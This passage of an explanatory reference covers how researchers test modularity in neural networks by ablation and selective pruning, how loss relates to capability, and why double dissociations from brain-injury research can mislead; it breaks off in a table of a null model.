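# Measuring modularity in neural networks by ablation, and how far loss stands for capability

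## What are modularity, ablation and loss?

A modular system has parts that do separate jobs, so an engineer can remove or repair one without disturbing the rest. It is hard to tell from the outside whether large neural networks are modular, because nobody assigns jobs to their parts. Training adjusts a very large number of weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) until the whole network performs well, and researchers have to find out afterwards how it is organised. One way is ablation, in which researchers disable the parts that seem to serve one skill, such as writing computer code, and check whether other skills survive. In language models, they usually judge the damage by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text.

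Modularity matters for at least two reasons. If a dangerous skill sat in its own set of neurons, a developer could delete those neurons before releasing the model and lose little else. Modularity would also make networks easier to understand. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) points out that an analyst can study the modules of a modular system one at a time and then combine the findings to explain the whole.

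### The parts of a transformer, and how to remove one

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which at first encodes little more than the token itself and its position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to predict the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

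Each layer makes two kinds of addition. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. As *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out, this information can only travel forward, so the prediction of a token depends on the tokens before it and never on later ones. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. If $\tilde{h}$ is the stream as it enters the block, then

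$$a = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}\,W_1), \qquad \text{output} = a\,W_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned weights and $\mathrm{act}$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry $a_j$ of the list $a$ is the activation of one neuron. Column $j$ of $W_1$ fixes what the neuron responds to. Row $j$ of $W_2$ is the vector that it adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly it responds.

All these contributions are added together, so a researcher can leave one out and run the rest of the model as usual. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), ablating a neuron means setting $a_j$ to zero at every position except the first and leaving the other neurons in the layer alone. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to larger parts. It multiplies the output of each attention head and each feed-forward block by a gate of 1 or 0,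 and a gate of 0 keeps that output from reaching the stream. The learned weights don't change, so setting the gate back to 1 undoes the damage, unlike pruning, which removes a part permanently.

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so an ablation needs a comparison. The usual one, which *Domain-Specific Jargon* includes, is to remove randomly selected parts and check whether removing the parts being studied does more harm. Removing a part also changes the input to later layers, which may then respond differently. An ablation therefore shows how the model behaves without a part, which may not match what the part contributed when it was present.

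### Structural and functional modularity

The word "modular" has two senses in this literature, and a network can satisfy one without the other.

Structural modularity concerns wiring. A network has it to the extent that its units fall into groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between. Filan and colleagues measured this by treating each neuron as a point in a graph and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. They then had an algorithm divide the graph into 12 groups and scored the division by

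$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{\text{weight of links leaving group } i}{\text{total link weight attached to group } i}.$$

A low score means that most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Trained image classifiers typically scored lower than the same networks before training. Many also scored lower than copies whose weights the researchers had shuffled within each layer, which rules out the possibility that a few large weights produced the grouping by accident. The measurement doesn't involve running the network on any input, so it shows how the network is connected but not what any group does.

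A network is functionally modular to the extent that different parts perform different functions and one function can be disrupted without the other. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give a clean example in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained a small network to add two separate pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. They then froze the weights and searched for a small subset that was enough to add the first pair. Removing that subset cut accuracy on the first pair from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. When they instead removed the subset for the second pair, accuracy was 21% on the second pair and 92% on the first. Neuropsychologists, who use the same logic on patients with brain injuries, call this pattern a double dissociation.

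Both pairs in this example call for the same operation, so a sensible design would use one adder for both. The network instead learned addition twice, in separate places, which Csordás and colleagues count as a failure to reuse what it had learned. Each pair also had its own input and output units, which made separation easy. So a functionally modular network can still be divided in a way that an engineer would avoid.

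How closely do the two senses track each other? Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a toy case to find out. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons. Each module saw one handwritten digit, and the task required them to exchange roughly one bit of information. The experimenters varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. The standard measure of structural modularity for this layout is

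$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no connection at all. At $Q = 0.4$ only about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remains, which most people would call a very modular network. Specialisation there was still weak, and it rose sharply only as $Q$ came close to the maximum.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find groups of neurons in image classifiers. They disabled each group and compared the harm with that from disabling random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clustered groups were among the most harmful to disable more often than chance would predict, but they were not always more harmful on average, so wiring is a fairly weak clue to function.

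Ablation tests modularity in the functional sense, which is the sense that matters for removing a skill. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report this modularity in current language models, where disabling neurons important for grammar largely spared reasoning. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable, because each occupies its own set of directions in the space of activations. Ablating whole neurons would miss this kind of modularity.

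### Loss, perplexity, bits per byte and accuracy

A language model's basic task is to assign a probability to each possible next token. The standard score is the next-token cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

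Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 nats per token. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is then $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. Perplexity is the inverse of this, $e^{L}$, or 7.39. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among a little more than seven tokens. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to 2.89 bits per token. These figures all carry the same information, but they can leave different impressions. A rise in loss of 0.1 nats sounds very small, but it raises perplexity by about 10.5% whatever the starting point.

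Per-token figures have a catch, which is that the tokenizer decides what counts as a token. A tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts a text into fewer, longer pieces, and longer pieces are harder to guess. The way out rests on an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the amount of information in a text stays the same however one cuts it up. One can therefore add up the loss over the whole text and divide by its length in bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. The result is bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes as

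$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

Here are two imaginary models with different tokenizers that predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500 | 500 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.72 |

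Anyone comparing the losses per token would call Model A much better, and the difference would be entirely an effect of the tokenizer.

Bits per byte is an improvement, but it is not entirely neutral between tokenizers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents it as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested that claim on models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. They reason that a fair measure should score all such models alike, but on English web text bits per byte favoured vocabularies of around 24,000 tokens. Scores for two published tokenizers with equally large vocabularies differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning, which is more than the whole score in the table above.

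Most ablation experiments avoid this problem because they compare a model with a damaged copy of itself, which uses the same tokenizer. The problem returns when researchers compare how modular different families of models are, since their tokenizers may differ.

Top-1 accuracy, the share of positions at which the model ranks the correct next token first, is a cruder measure than loss. If damage cuts the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.5 and the token still ranks first, the loss at that position rises by 0.59 nats but top-1 accuracy does not change. When two tokens are nearly tied, a smaller rise in loss can change the accuracy. A drop from 0.40 to 0.34 raises the loss by only 0.16 nats, but if another token has a probability of 0.35, the model now gets the token wrong.

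### Capability

None of these scores directly measures whether a model can do something useful. A capability is what a model can do on a task, and it is measured by success on that task, such as whether a program runs or the answer to a sum is right. Loss is averaged over every token of the text, including the commas, though success on a task may depend on only a few tokens. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for comparing losses across many kinds of text, warns that frequent strings can obscure differences on rarer ones.

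For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the correct answer into three terms, which come from giving one of the listed options at all, picking the right option, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second term. In one of their untrained models, the loss on correct answers to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, was about 135 bits per answer. About 95 bits came from producing a listed option and 40 from choosing the right one. The third term was zero because each option had only one spelling. Moving to a much larger vocabulary added 27.8 bits to the loss, while accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

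Loss and capability were also only weakly correlated in trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and compared each version's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its score on that benchmark. The strongest correlation, on a set of school mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, so noise alone would weaken the correlations. It is also indirect, because the versions differed in their tokenizers, whereas an ablated model differs from the original in its missing parts. The result shows that loss and capability don't always change together, but not how closely they do after ablation.

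That gap matters for any claim that a network has separable skills, since the usual evidence is a score on next-token prediction. An early pruning test of language models, from 2023, tried to remove coding ability while keeping general ability, and its write-up named two limitations. Small changes in loss can go with large changes in capability, so the test may have overstated the separation by missing damage to the skills that seemed to survive. It may also have understated the separation, because the general text contained code and a model that had lost only its coding ability would still have scored lower on that text. The write-up did not estimate the size of either error.

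## How does a pruning test of separability work, and what has it found?

The idea behind that 2023 test had already appeared in *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), a post from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The post describes feeding ten texts (news articles, machine-learning papers and pieces of code) to two sizes of OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, and comparing the resulting internal vectors. Some kinds of text produced recognisably similar vectors, but this is far from enough to show that the models have separate parts, and the post reports no strong evidence for or against modularity.

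The post suggests a more decisive test, which is to remove everything except the parts that write code and then give the model a passage of Shakespeare. If the right parts are left, the model should continue in code whatever the prompt. The post also notes that one could cheat by tampering with the last step, where the model turns the residual stream into probabilities for tokens. The output would then look like code while the model went on processing Shakespeare.

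The 2023 test replaced the Shakespeare prompt with an easier measurement, the change in prediction accuracy on two sets of text as neurons are removed. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) refined the procedure, named it selective pruning, and applied it to more models. The aim is to lower performance on one set of text, the forget set, while preserving it on the other, the retain set.

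### Choosing which neurons to remove

Pochinkov and Schoots first run the model on enough text from each set to collect 100,000 next-token predictions, and record how strongly each neuron responds at each token. Most neurons stay at or near zero on most inputs. They cite research on BERT, an older language model, which found that more than 80% of inputs activate fewer than 10% of the feed-forward neurons. So a neuron that is often far from zero on code but rarely on other text plausibly helps the model process code.

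There are several ways to put a number on "far from zero". Let $z(d)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at token $d$, let $|D|$ be the number of tokens in dataset $D$, and let $\bar{z}$ be the neuron's mean activation on $D$. Pochinkov and Schoots define four importance functions:

$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d \in D : z(d) > 0\}}{|D|}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|,$$

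$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} z(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \left(z(d) - \bar{z}\right)^2}.$$

Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, and the mean absolute activation is its average size. The root mean square gives extra weight to large activations. The standard deviation measures how much the activation varies, on the reasoning that a value that never changes carries no information. Whichever function they use, the neuron's score is the ratio

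$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four tokens of code, and 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 on four tokens of general text. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the four functions give:

| Importance function | On code | On general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
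| Frequency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Mean absolute | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Root mean square | 1.58 | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 0.17 | 7.1 |

All four measures mark this as a neuron for code, but frequency does so much less strongly because it counts a weak response the same as a strong one. The 2023 test used frequency for feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used the mean absolute activation, which they found the most reliable. The choice of measure barely mattered for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, but it made a substantial difference for those of Galactica, another Meta model.

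The score is a ratio, so it measures how specific a neuron is to code, not how much the neuron contributes. If all the activations in the example were a hundred times smaller, the score would barely change. The score is also only a guess based on activity, because nobody has yet removed the neuron to see what happens.

Pochinkov and Schoots then take the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and set the weights into and out of them to zero. They measure top-1 accuracy on both sets, recompute every score on the damaged model, remove the next 2%, and continue for 50 steps until no feed-forward neurons are left. They recompute the scores because other neurons may take over the function of those already removed. They also tried ranking the neurons only once, on the intact model, and removing them in that order. This worked about as well at first, but in later steps accuracy on code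 sometimes rose as they removed more neurons.

For comparison, they remove neurons at random. They do not prune the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Pruning those might just ban certain words, which would be close to the cheat described in the 2022 post.

### Pruning trajectories and the area score

Each pruning step yields an accuracy on the forget set and an accuracy on the retain set. Plotting one against the other gives the pruning trajectory. If the horizontal axis shows accuracy on code and the vertical axis shows accuracy on general text, each as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy, then the intact model is at (1, 1) and a model with no accuracy left is at (0, 0).

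Random pruning should harm both skills about equally, so its trajectory should run roughly down the diagonal. If code relied only on neurons that general text didn't use, selective pruning would first move the model left along the top edge, as it lost all its accuracy on code and none on general text, and then down the left edge. Real trajectories lie between these two.

The 2023 test summed up each trajectory by the area underneath it. The diagonal cuts the unit square in half, so doubling the area gives the diagonal a score of 1.0. A perfect removal of code would score 2, and a perfect removal of everything except code would score 0. The distance from 1 then gives a separability percentage:

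$$\text{separability} = 100 \times |1 - A|,$$

where $A$ is the doubled area.

Suppose a trajectory has one measurement between its two ends, at which the model keeps 20% of its accuracy on code and 80% of its accuracy on general text. The points are (1, 1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0). The triangle under the line from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) has an area of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The trapezium under the line from (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 1) has an area of $0.8 \times \tfrac{0.8 + 1}{2} = 0.72$. The total area is 0.80, so $A = 1.6$ and the separability is 60%.

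For any trajectory with a single bend at $(c, g)$, the same sum simplifies to $A = 1 + g - c$. The score therefore depends only on the difference between $g$ and $c$, so it can rate two models equally when a developer would be unlikely to consider them equally good. A model that loses 60% of its accuracy on code and none on general text, at (0.4, 1), scores 60%. So does a model that loses all its accuracy on code and 40% of its accuracy on general text, at (0, 0.6).

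The write-up of the 2023 test calls the area score flawed. The score may not rise in proportion to real modularity, and it isn't corrected for how random pruning did on the same model. It also covers the whole pruning trajectory, including the part where the model can barely predict anything. The write-up suggests that later work look only at models whose loss is still close to the original, because those are the only ones anyone would want to use.

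### How well coding separated from general text

The 2023 test covered OPT and Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific text. It compared code from GitHub with the Pile, a large, mixed text collection assembled by the research group EleutherAI. The larger models were about 65–75% separable on this pair and the smaller ones about 45–65%. Pruning worked in both directions, with areas of 1.4–1.7 for removing code and 0.3–0.7 for keeping only code. But attempts to keep only code seemed to reach a limit. The author suspected this was because programs contain English comments, so a model needs some general English even to predict code.

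Separating Python from code in general was much harder. The smaller models were at most 20% separable, and for some of them selective pruning did hardly better than random pruning. The larger models reached 20–35%. One would expect this if a model uses many of the same neurons for every programming language, though the scoring may instead have been too crude to tell the relevant neurons apart.

Pochinkov and Schoots added Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. About 10% of the Pile is code, so they partly fixed the contamination problem by removing the documents labelled as coming from GitHub before using the Pile as the general text. They think a more thorough clean-up would have improved separability slightly.

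The largest OPT model tested has 6.7 billion weights. When pruning had lowered its accuracy on the Pile by 5% of the original value, it had lost around 35% of its accuracy on code. When it had lost 20% on the Pile, it had lost around 80% on code, which is the point used in the worked example above. Adding the 5% point to that example's trajectory raises the separability only from 60% to 63%, so the area score hardly reflects the early part of the pruning, when the model is still in good condition.

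The milder pruning leaves the model with about two-thirds of its accuracy on code, so it is far from removing the skill. The harsher pruning seriously reduces accuracy on both code and general text. The intact OPT-1.3B, a smaller related model, predicted 70.5% of code tokens and 51.3% of Pile tokens correctly. Relative losses of 80% on code and 20% on general text would reduce those figures to about 14% and 41%.

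The result looks more dramatic in perplexity. Pruning the same large OPT model raised its perplexity 64-fold on code and 2-fold on the Pile, which correspond to loss increases of about 4.16 and 0.69 nats. The pruning is clearly selective, but doubling perplexity on general text is still heavy damage.

Some image classes could be removed with much less damage to other abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned a vision transformer, which applies the same architecture to patches of an image, to remove its ability to recognise one class out of a hundred. Its accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. For mushrooms, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3.0%, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.3 points. Recognising rockets is a far narrower skill than writing code, so these results are weak evidence on whether a broad ability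 can be removed from a language model.

OPT and Galactica date from 2022 and Pythia from 2023, and the largest models tested had about 7 billion weights. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for the much larger models that came later.

### Feed-forward neurons against attention neurons

Attention heads can also be pruned in small pieces. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers, mixes it with the lists from earlier positions, and converts the mixed list into a vector that it adds to the stream. Pochinkov and Schoots treat each entry in the mixed list as a neuron and score it the same way as a feed-forward neuron, except that frequency isn't a meaningful score here because nothing in an attention head sets the entries to zero.

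They compared the two targets by the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile at any of the 50 steps. A larger gap means more selective pruning.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward pruning was more selective than attention pruning in three of the four models, by a factor of two in OPT. In Pythia there was no real difference. Pochinkov and Schoots write that feed-forward pruning was marginally better there, but these figures put attention pruning marginally ahead. Another measure counts a prediction as right if the correct token is among the model's top ten, and ignores the 50 most common tokens. On that measure, feed-forward pruning was slightly more selective in Pythia, with a gap of 38.7 points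 compared with 37.4 for attention pruning. Removing whole attention heads was much less selective than either on the same measure, with gaps of only 15 to 19 points.

The 2023 test had suggested the same, and its author guessed that attention does general work while feed-forward layers are more task-specific. But a head that looks general under one scoring rule may still be essential to a particular skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling just five of more than a thousand attention heads can severely impair a model's mathematics while leaving its general knowledge intact. The ranking also depends on which data the model is meant to forget and which it is meant to keep. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove performance on the Pile and keep performance on code, some ways of pruning attention did worse than random removal.

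Pochinkov and Schoots think Pythia was less separable than the other models because it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were all trained with it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to remove, but they now suspect that it makes individual neurons more specialised. If so, developers could train for separability. The evidence is thin, because only one of the four families lacked dropout, and it also differed from the others in its training data. Training two copies of one model, one with dropout and one without, would be a much better test.

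### Removing toxic comments

Most of these results are about predicting text, but Pochinkov and Schoots also ran a small test on what models write. They chose which neurons to prune using online comments labelled as toxic or civil, then had each model continue a short prompt 1,000 times and counted the toxic continuations.

In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, they pruned 6.5% of the attention neurons. The toxic share fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, they pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in a single step. The toxic share fell from 1.5% to zero, and the score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

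This is closer to a capability than next-token accuracy is, and the side effects look small. But the counts are small too. The Llama result is a change from about 15 toxic comments in 1,000 to none, all from one prompt. Further pruning can also destroy a model that seemed almost unharmed. After two such steps, the model's MMLU score dropped to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had removed a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations on which the rest of the network depended. This did not happen when they pruned only attention neurons.

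### Mistral 7B and vision transformers

Code against everything else is a single comparison. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used the same approach to map how 19 kinds of text relate to one another in Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. For each kind of text in turn, they removed feed-forward neurons until top-1 accuracy on it had fallen by about a fifth. They then measured accuracy on all the other kinds, and on MMLU subject by subject. On average they had to remove only 3.4% of the feed-forward neurons, though the number varied a lot between kinds of text. (Their printed formula has the ratio upside down, with general text on top. This looks like a slip, since it would pick out the wrong neurons.)

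Many of the effects made sense. Pruning the neurons most specific to GitHub code cut accuracy on GitHub to 79% of its original level, while accuracy on text that wasn't mainly code stayed between 88% and 100%. The largest loss in that group, to 88%, was on StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with many questions about programming. But pruning for StackExchange also cut accuracy on GitHub to 79%, almost as low as accuracy on StackExchange itself. Accuracy on code seems to depend heavily on the neurons used for StackExchange, while accuracy on StackExchange depends less on the neurons most specific to code.

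Pruning for PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, left 79% of the next-token accuracy on those papers. Exam scores fell to 65% of their original level in professional medicine and 70% in college biology, but only to 98% in professional law. Accuracy on the papers therefore fell by about a fifth, while the medicine score fell by about a third. The true loss of knowledge may be greater, because guessing alone earns about a quarter of the marks on a four-option test.

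Other results are hard to explain. Pruning for a collection of legal documents left the score in professional law unchanged, which suggests that predicting court opinions and answering questions about law use rather different neurons. Pruning for philosophy papers cut accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44%, compared with 78% after pruning for the proceedings themselves. Pruning for code raised the score in abstract algebra to 118% of its original level, but that subject has only 100 questions, so a few lucky answers could account for the rise.

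Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the exercise on a vision transformer with 20 broad groups of images. This took more pruning, about 12.5% of the feed-forward neurons on average. Accuracy tended to fall together on related groups, such as fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. The pruning was reasonably selective when they aimed to halve accuracy on the target group, but much less so when they aimed for a drop of 80%. They attributed the weaker selectivity to the attention layers, which they had left intact and which probably still carried a strong signal about the image.

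As a control, they ran the same selection on networks with random weights and measured how far the neurons chosen for one kind of text overlapped with those chosen for another. The pattern of overlaps was correlated with the pattern in the trained networks. They take this as some support for the view that a network's starting weights already contain useful structure, which training then refines. The correlation may instead come from similarities between the texts. Two kinds of medical text share a vocabulary, and similar inputs will activate similar neurons even in a random network. In that case, the scores partly measure resemblance between texts rather than a division of labour that the model has learned.

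Training reduced most of the overlaps in Mistral, but those between closely related texts, such as medical abstracts and full medical papers, held steady or grew. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) followed this kind of organisation through training and found that the grouping of neurons into modules settles early, before the functions of individual neurons do.

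Pochinkov and colleagues also divided each feed-forward layer of Mistral into 128 equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar input weights. They then checked whether the neurons selected for a given kind of text were concentrated in a few clusters or spread evenly across all of them. The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in the random one. This concentration was clearest in the layers nearest the input and output, and weaker in the middle layers.

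## Does selective damage prove that a network has modules?

Pruning the neurons most specific to code harms code far more than general text, and pruning those most specific to general text does the reverse. This does not necessarily mean that the model has one part for code and another for everything else. Neuropsychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether similar inferences from brain injuries are sound, and many of their objections apply to networks too.

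### From dissociation to modules

When a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. For example, damage to the temporal lobes can leave a patient poor at telling things apart by sight. If the same patient can still tell things apart by touch, those lobes may serve vision in particular, or the visual task may just be easier to disrupt. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the usual remedy to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 asked for a second patient with damage somewhere else and the opposite pattern, impaired touch and intact sight. Together, the two patients rule out the explanation that one task is simply easier to disrupt.

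Teuber thought that "conclusive proof" required this double dissociation. Davies argues that it is not proof and that neuropsychology never needed it to be. Separate modules are one explanation of the two patients' deficits, and researchers should accept it only if it explains them better than the alternatives do. Inferring modules from the deficits also depends on the assumptions that the mind has separable components, that injury removes components without reorganising the rest, and that all healthy people have the same components.

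*Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists several ways that evidence from patients with brain damage can mislead. Patients may have differed before their injuries, their brains may have reorganised afterwards, and one task may demand more resources than another. Ablation experiments largely avoid the first two problems, but not the third. Researchers can damage two copies of the same model, which were identical beforehand, and test each without further training. Later layers may still compensate for the missing part in the same forward pass, an effect called self-repair.

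### The harder task fails first

Davies describes an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who studied how rats ran mazes after losing parts of the cortex. Destroying more than about 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. So a rat that had lost 30% would fail the complex maze and pass the simple one. This would not show that rats have a module for complex mazes, because both mazes use the same tissue and the complex one needs more of it. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact.

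The same thing can happen in a pruned network. If performance on general text equals the fraction of neurons left, and performance on code equals the square of that fraction, then removing half the neurons at random leaves 50% of the performance on general text and 25% on code. With code on the horizontal axis, the pruning trajectory is $y = \sqrt{x}$, which has an area of 2/3 and a separability of 33%, even though the network has no modules and the pruning did not target code. Comparing selective with random pruning reveals the problem, because random pruning gives the same 33%.

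A double dissociation, where one patient does better on the first task and another does better on the second, is another safeguard. Suppose both tasks draw on a single resource, and having less of it never improves performance. A patient with less of the resource will then do no better on either task than a patient with more, so differences in that resource alone can't produce a double dissociation.

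A system without modules can also appear to show a double dissociation, in which one patient is worse at one task and another patient is worse at the other. Suppose that, as damage increases, performance on the first task declines steadily while performance on the second stays high and then drops sharply. A mildly injured patient will then be worse at the first task, and a badly injured patient worse at the second. Researchers therefore need to compare the two patients on each task, as well as the two tasks in each patient. Shallice recommends relying on "classical" dissociations, in which the patient does the spared task at a normal level, and on "strong" ones, in which the patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one.

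The network that learned to add two pairs of numbers passes this test easily, because each damaged copy did far better than the other on one of the pairs. The 2023 pruning test also showed selective damage in both directions, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't fully explain that result.

### Crossed deficits without matching modules

Even a real double dissociation can suggest the wrong modules. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a small network to read 40 words, half of them concrete, such as TENT, and half abstract, such as RENT. The network turns each word's spelling into a pattern of meaning, then turns the meaning into a pronunciation. A direct pathway runs from spelling to meaning. A second, "clean-up" pathway loops from the meaning units through extra units and back, and it pulls a roughly correct pattern towards the meaning of a word the network knows.

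Plaut and Shallice damaged each set of connections 50 times at each of nine levels of severity. The average results crossed over:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from spelling into the direct pathway | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning to the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Real patients show both patterns. People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words better, but one patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. Some researchers had concluded that the brain stores the meanings of abstract and concrete words in separate places.

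In this network, the explanation is different. Plaut and Shallice had given concrete words more features of meaning, so these words get more help from the clean-up pathway and survive damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words get little help from the clean-up pathway, so many survive when that pathway is badly damaged. The whole network takes part in reading both kinds of word.

The network does have parts. Its two pathways do different jobs, and Plaut and Shallice assume that an injury can damage one and spare the other. The double dissociation is good evidence that the pathways differ, but labeling them "concrete" and "abstract" would be a mistake. Pruning tests can lead to the same mistake. Code differs from prose in many ways, including how often it repeats exact strings, so neurons labeled "code neurons" might be doing something like copying.

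A follow-up, Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), examined how much the outcome varied between lesions of equal size. Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, which is worrying for a field that often relies on single patients. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism, and argues that they were just the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who damages a network many times and reports the two most lopsided results can find a double dissociation. Other modellers have concluded that valid double dissociations do not arise in fully distributed networks. If they are right, Plaut's result depended on the separate pathways.

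The inference can also miss modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* uses systematic lesions of a simple electrical system to argue that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules of a modular system. In a car, for example, the fuel pump and the spark plugs are separate parts, but removing either stops the engine.

Jonas and Kording (2017) lesioned a simulated microprocessor running old video games. Removing some transistors stopped one game but not the others, though no engineer had designed a transistor for a particular game. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable way to uncover structure in general, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits.

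### Selection by contrast

Selective pruning has a further problem that Lashley's experiments on rats did not. Researchers remove the neurons whose scores differ most between two datasets, then report that the damage differs between those datasets. This procedure guarantees some selectivity as long as neurons differ at all and their scores partly reflect what they do.

A simple null model gives an idea of how much selectivity to expect without modules. (It is this reference's own calculation, not a published result.) Suppose each of a very large number of neurons contributes an amount $a$ to task A and an amount $b$ to task B, and performance on each task is the sum of the contributions that remain after ablation. The two amounts are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, so small contributions are common and large ones are rare.

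Let $u = a/(a+b)$ be the share of a neuron's total contribution that goes to A. For exponential distributions, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the size of the total. Every degree of preference is therefore equally common, and there is no cluster of A-neurons or B-neurons to find. Ranking neurons by $a/b$ puts them in the same order as ranking them by $u$, so removing the top fraction $q$ removes every neuron with $u > 1-q$. The losses are

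$$\text{A lost} = \int_{1-q}^{1} 2u\,du = 2q - q^2, \qquad \text{B lost} = \int_{1-q}^{1} 2(1-u)\,du = q^2.$$

Removing the top 10% takes away 19% of task A but only 1% of task B. Removing the bottom 10% does the reverse, so the two results together are a double dissociation.

The last column of this table shows a third task, C, whose contributions are independent of the other two.

| Neurons removed | A left | B left | C left |
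|---|---|---|---|
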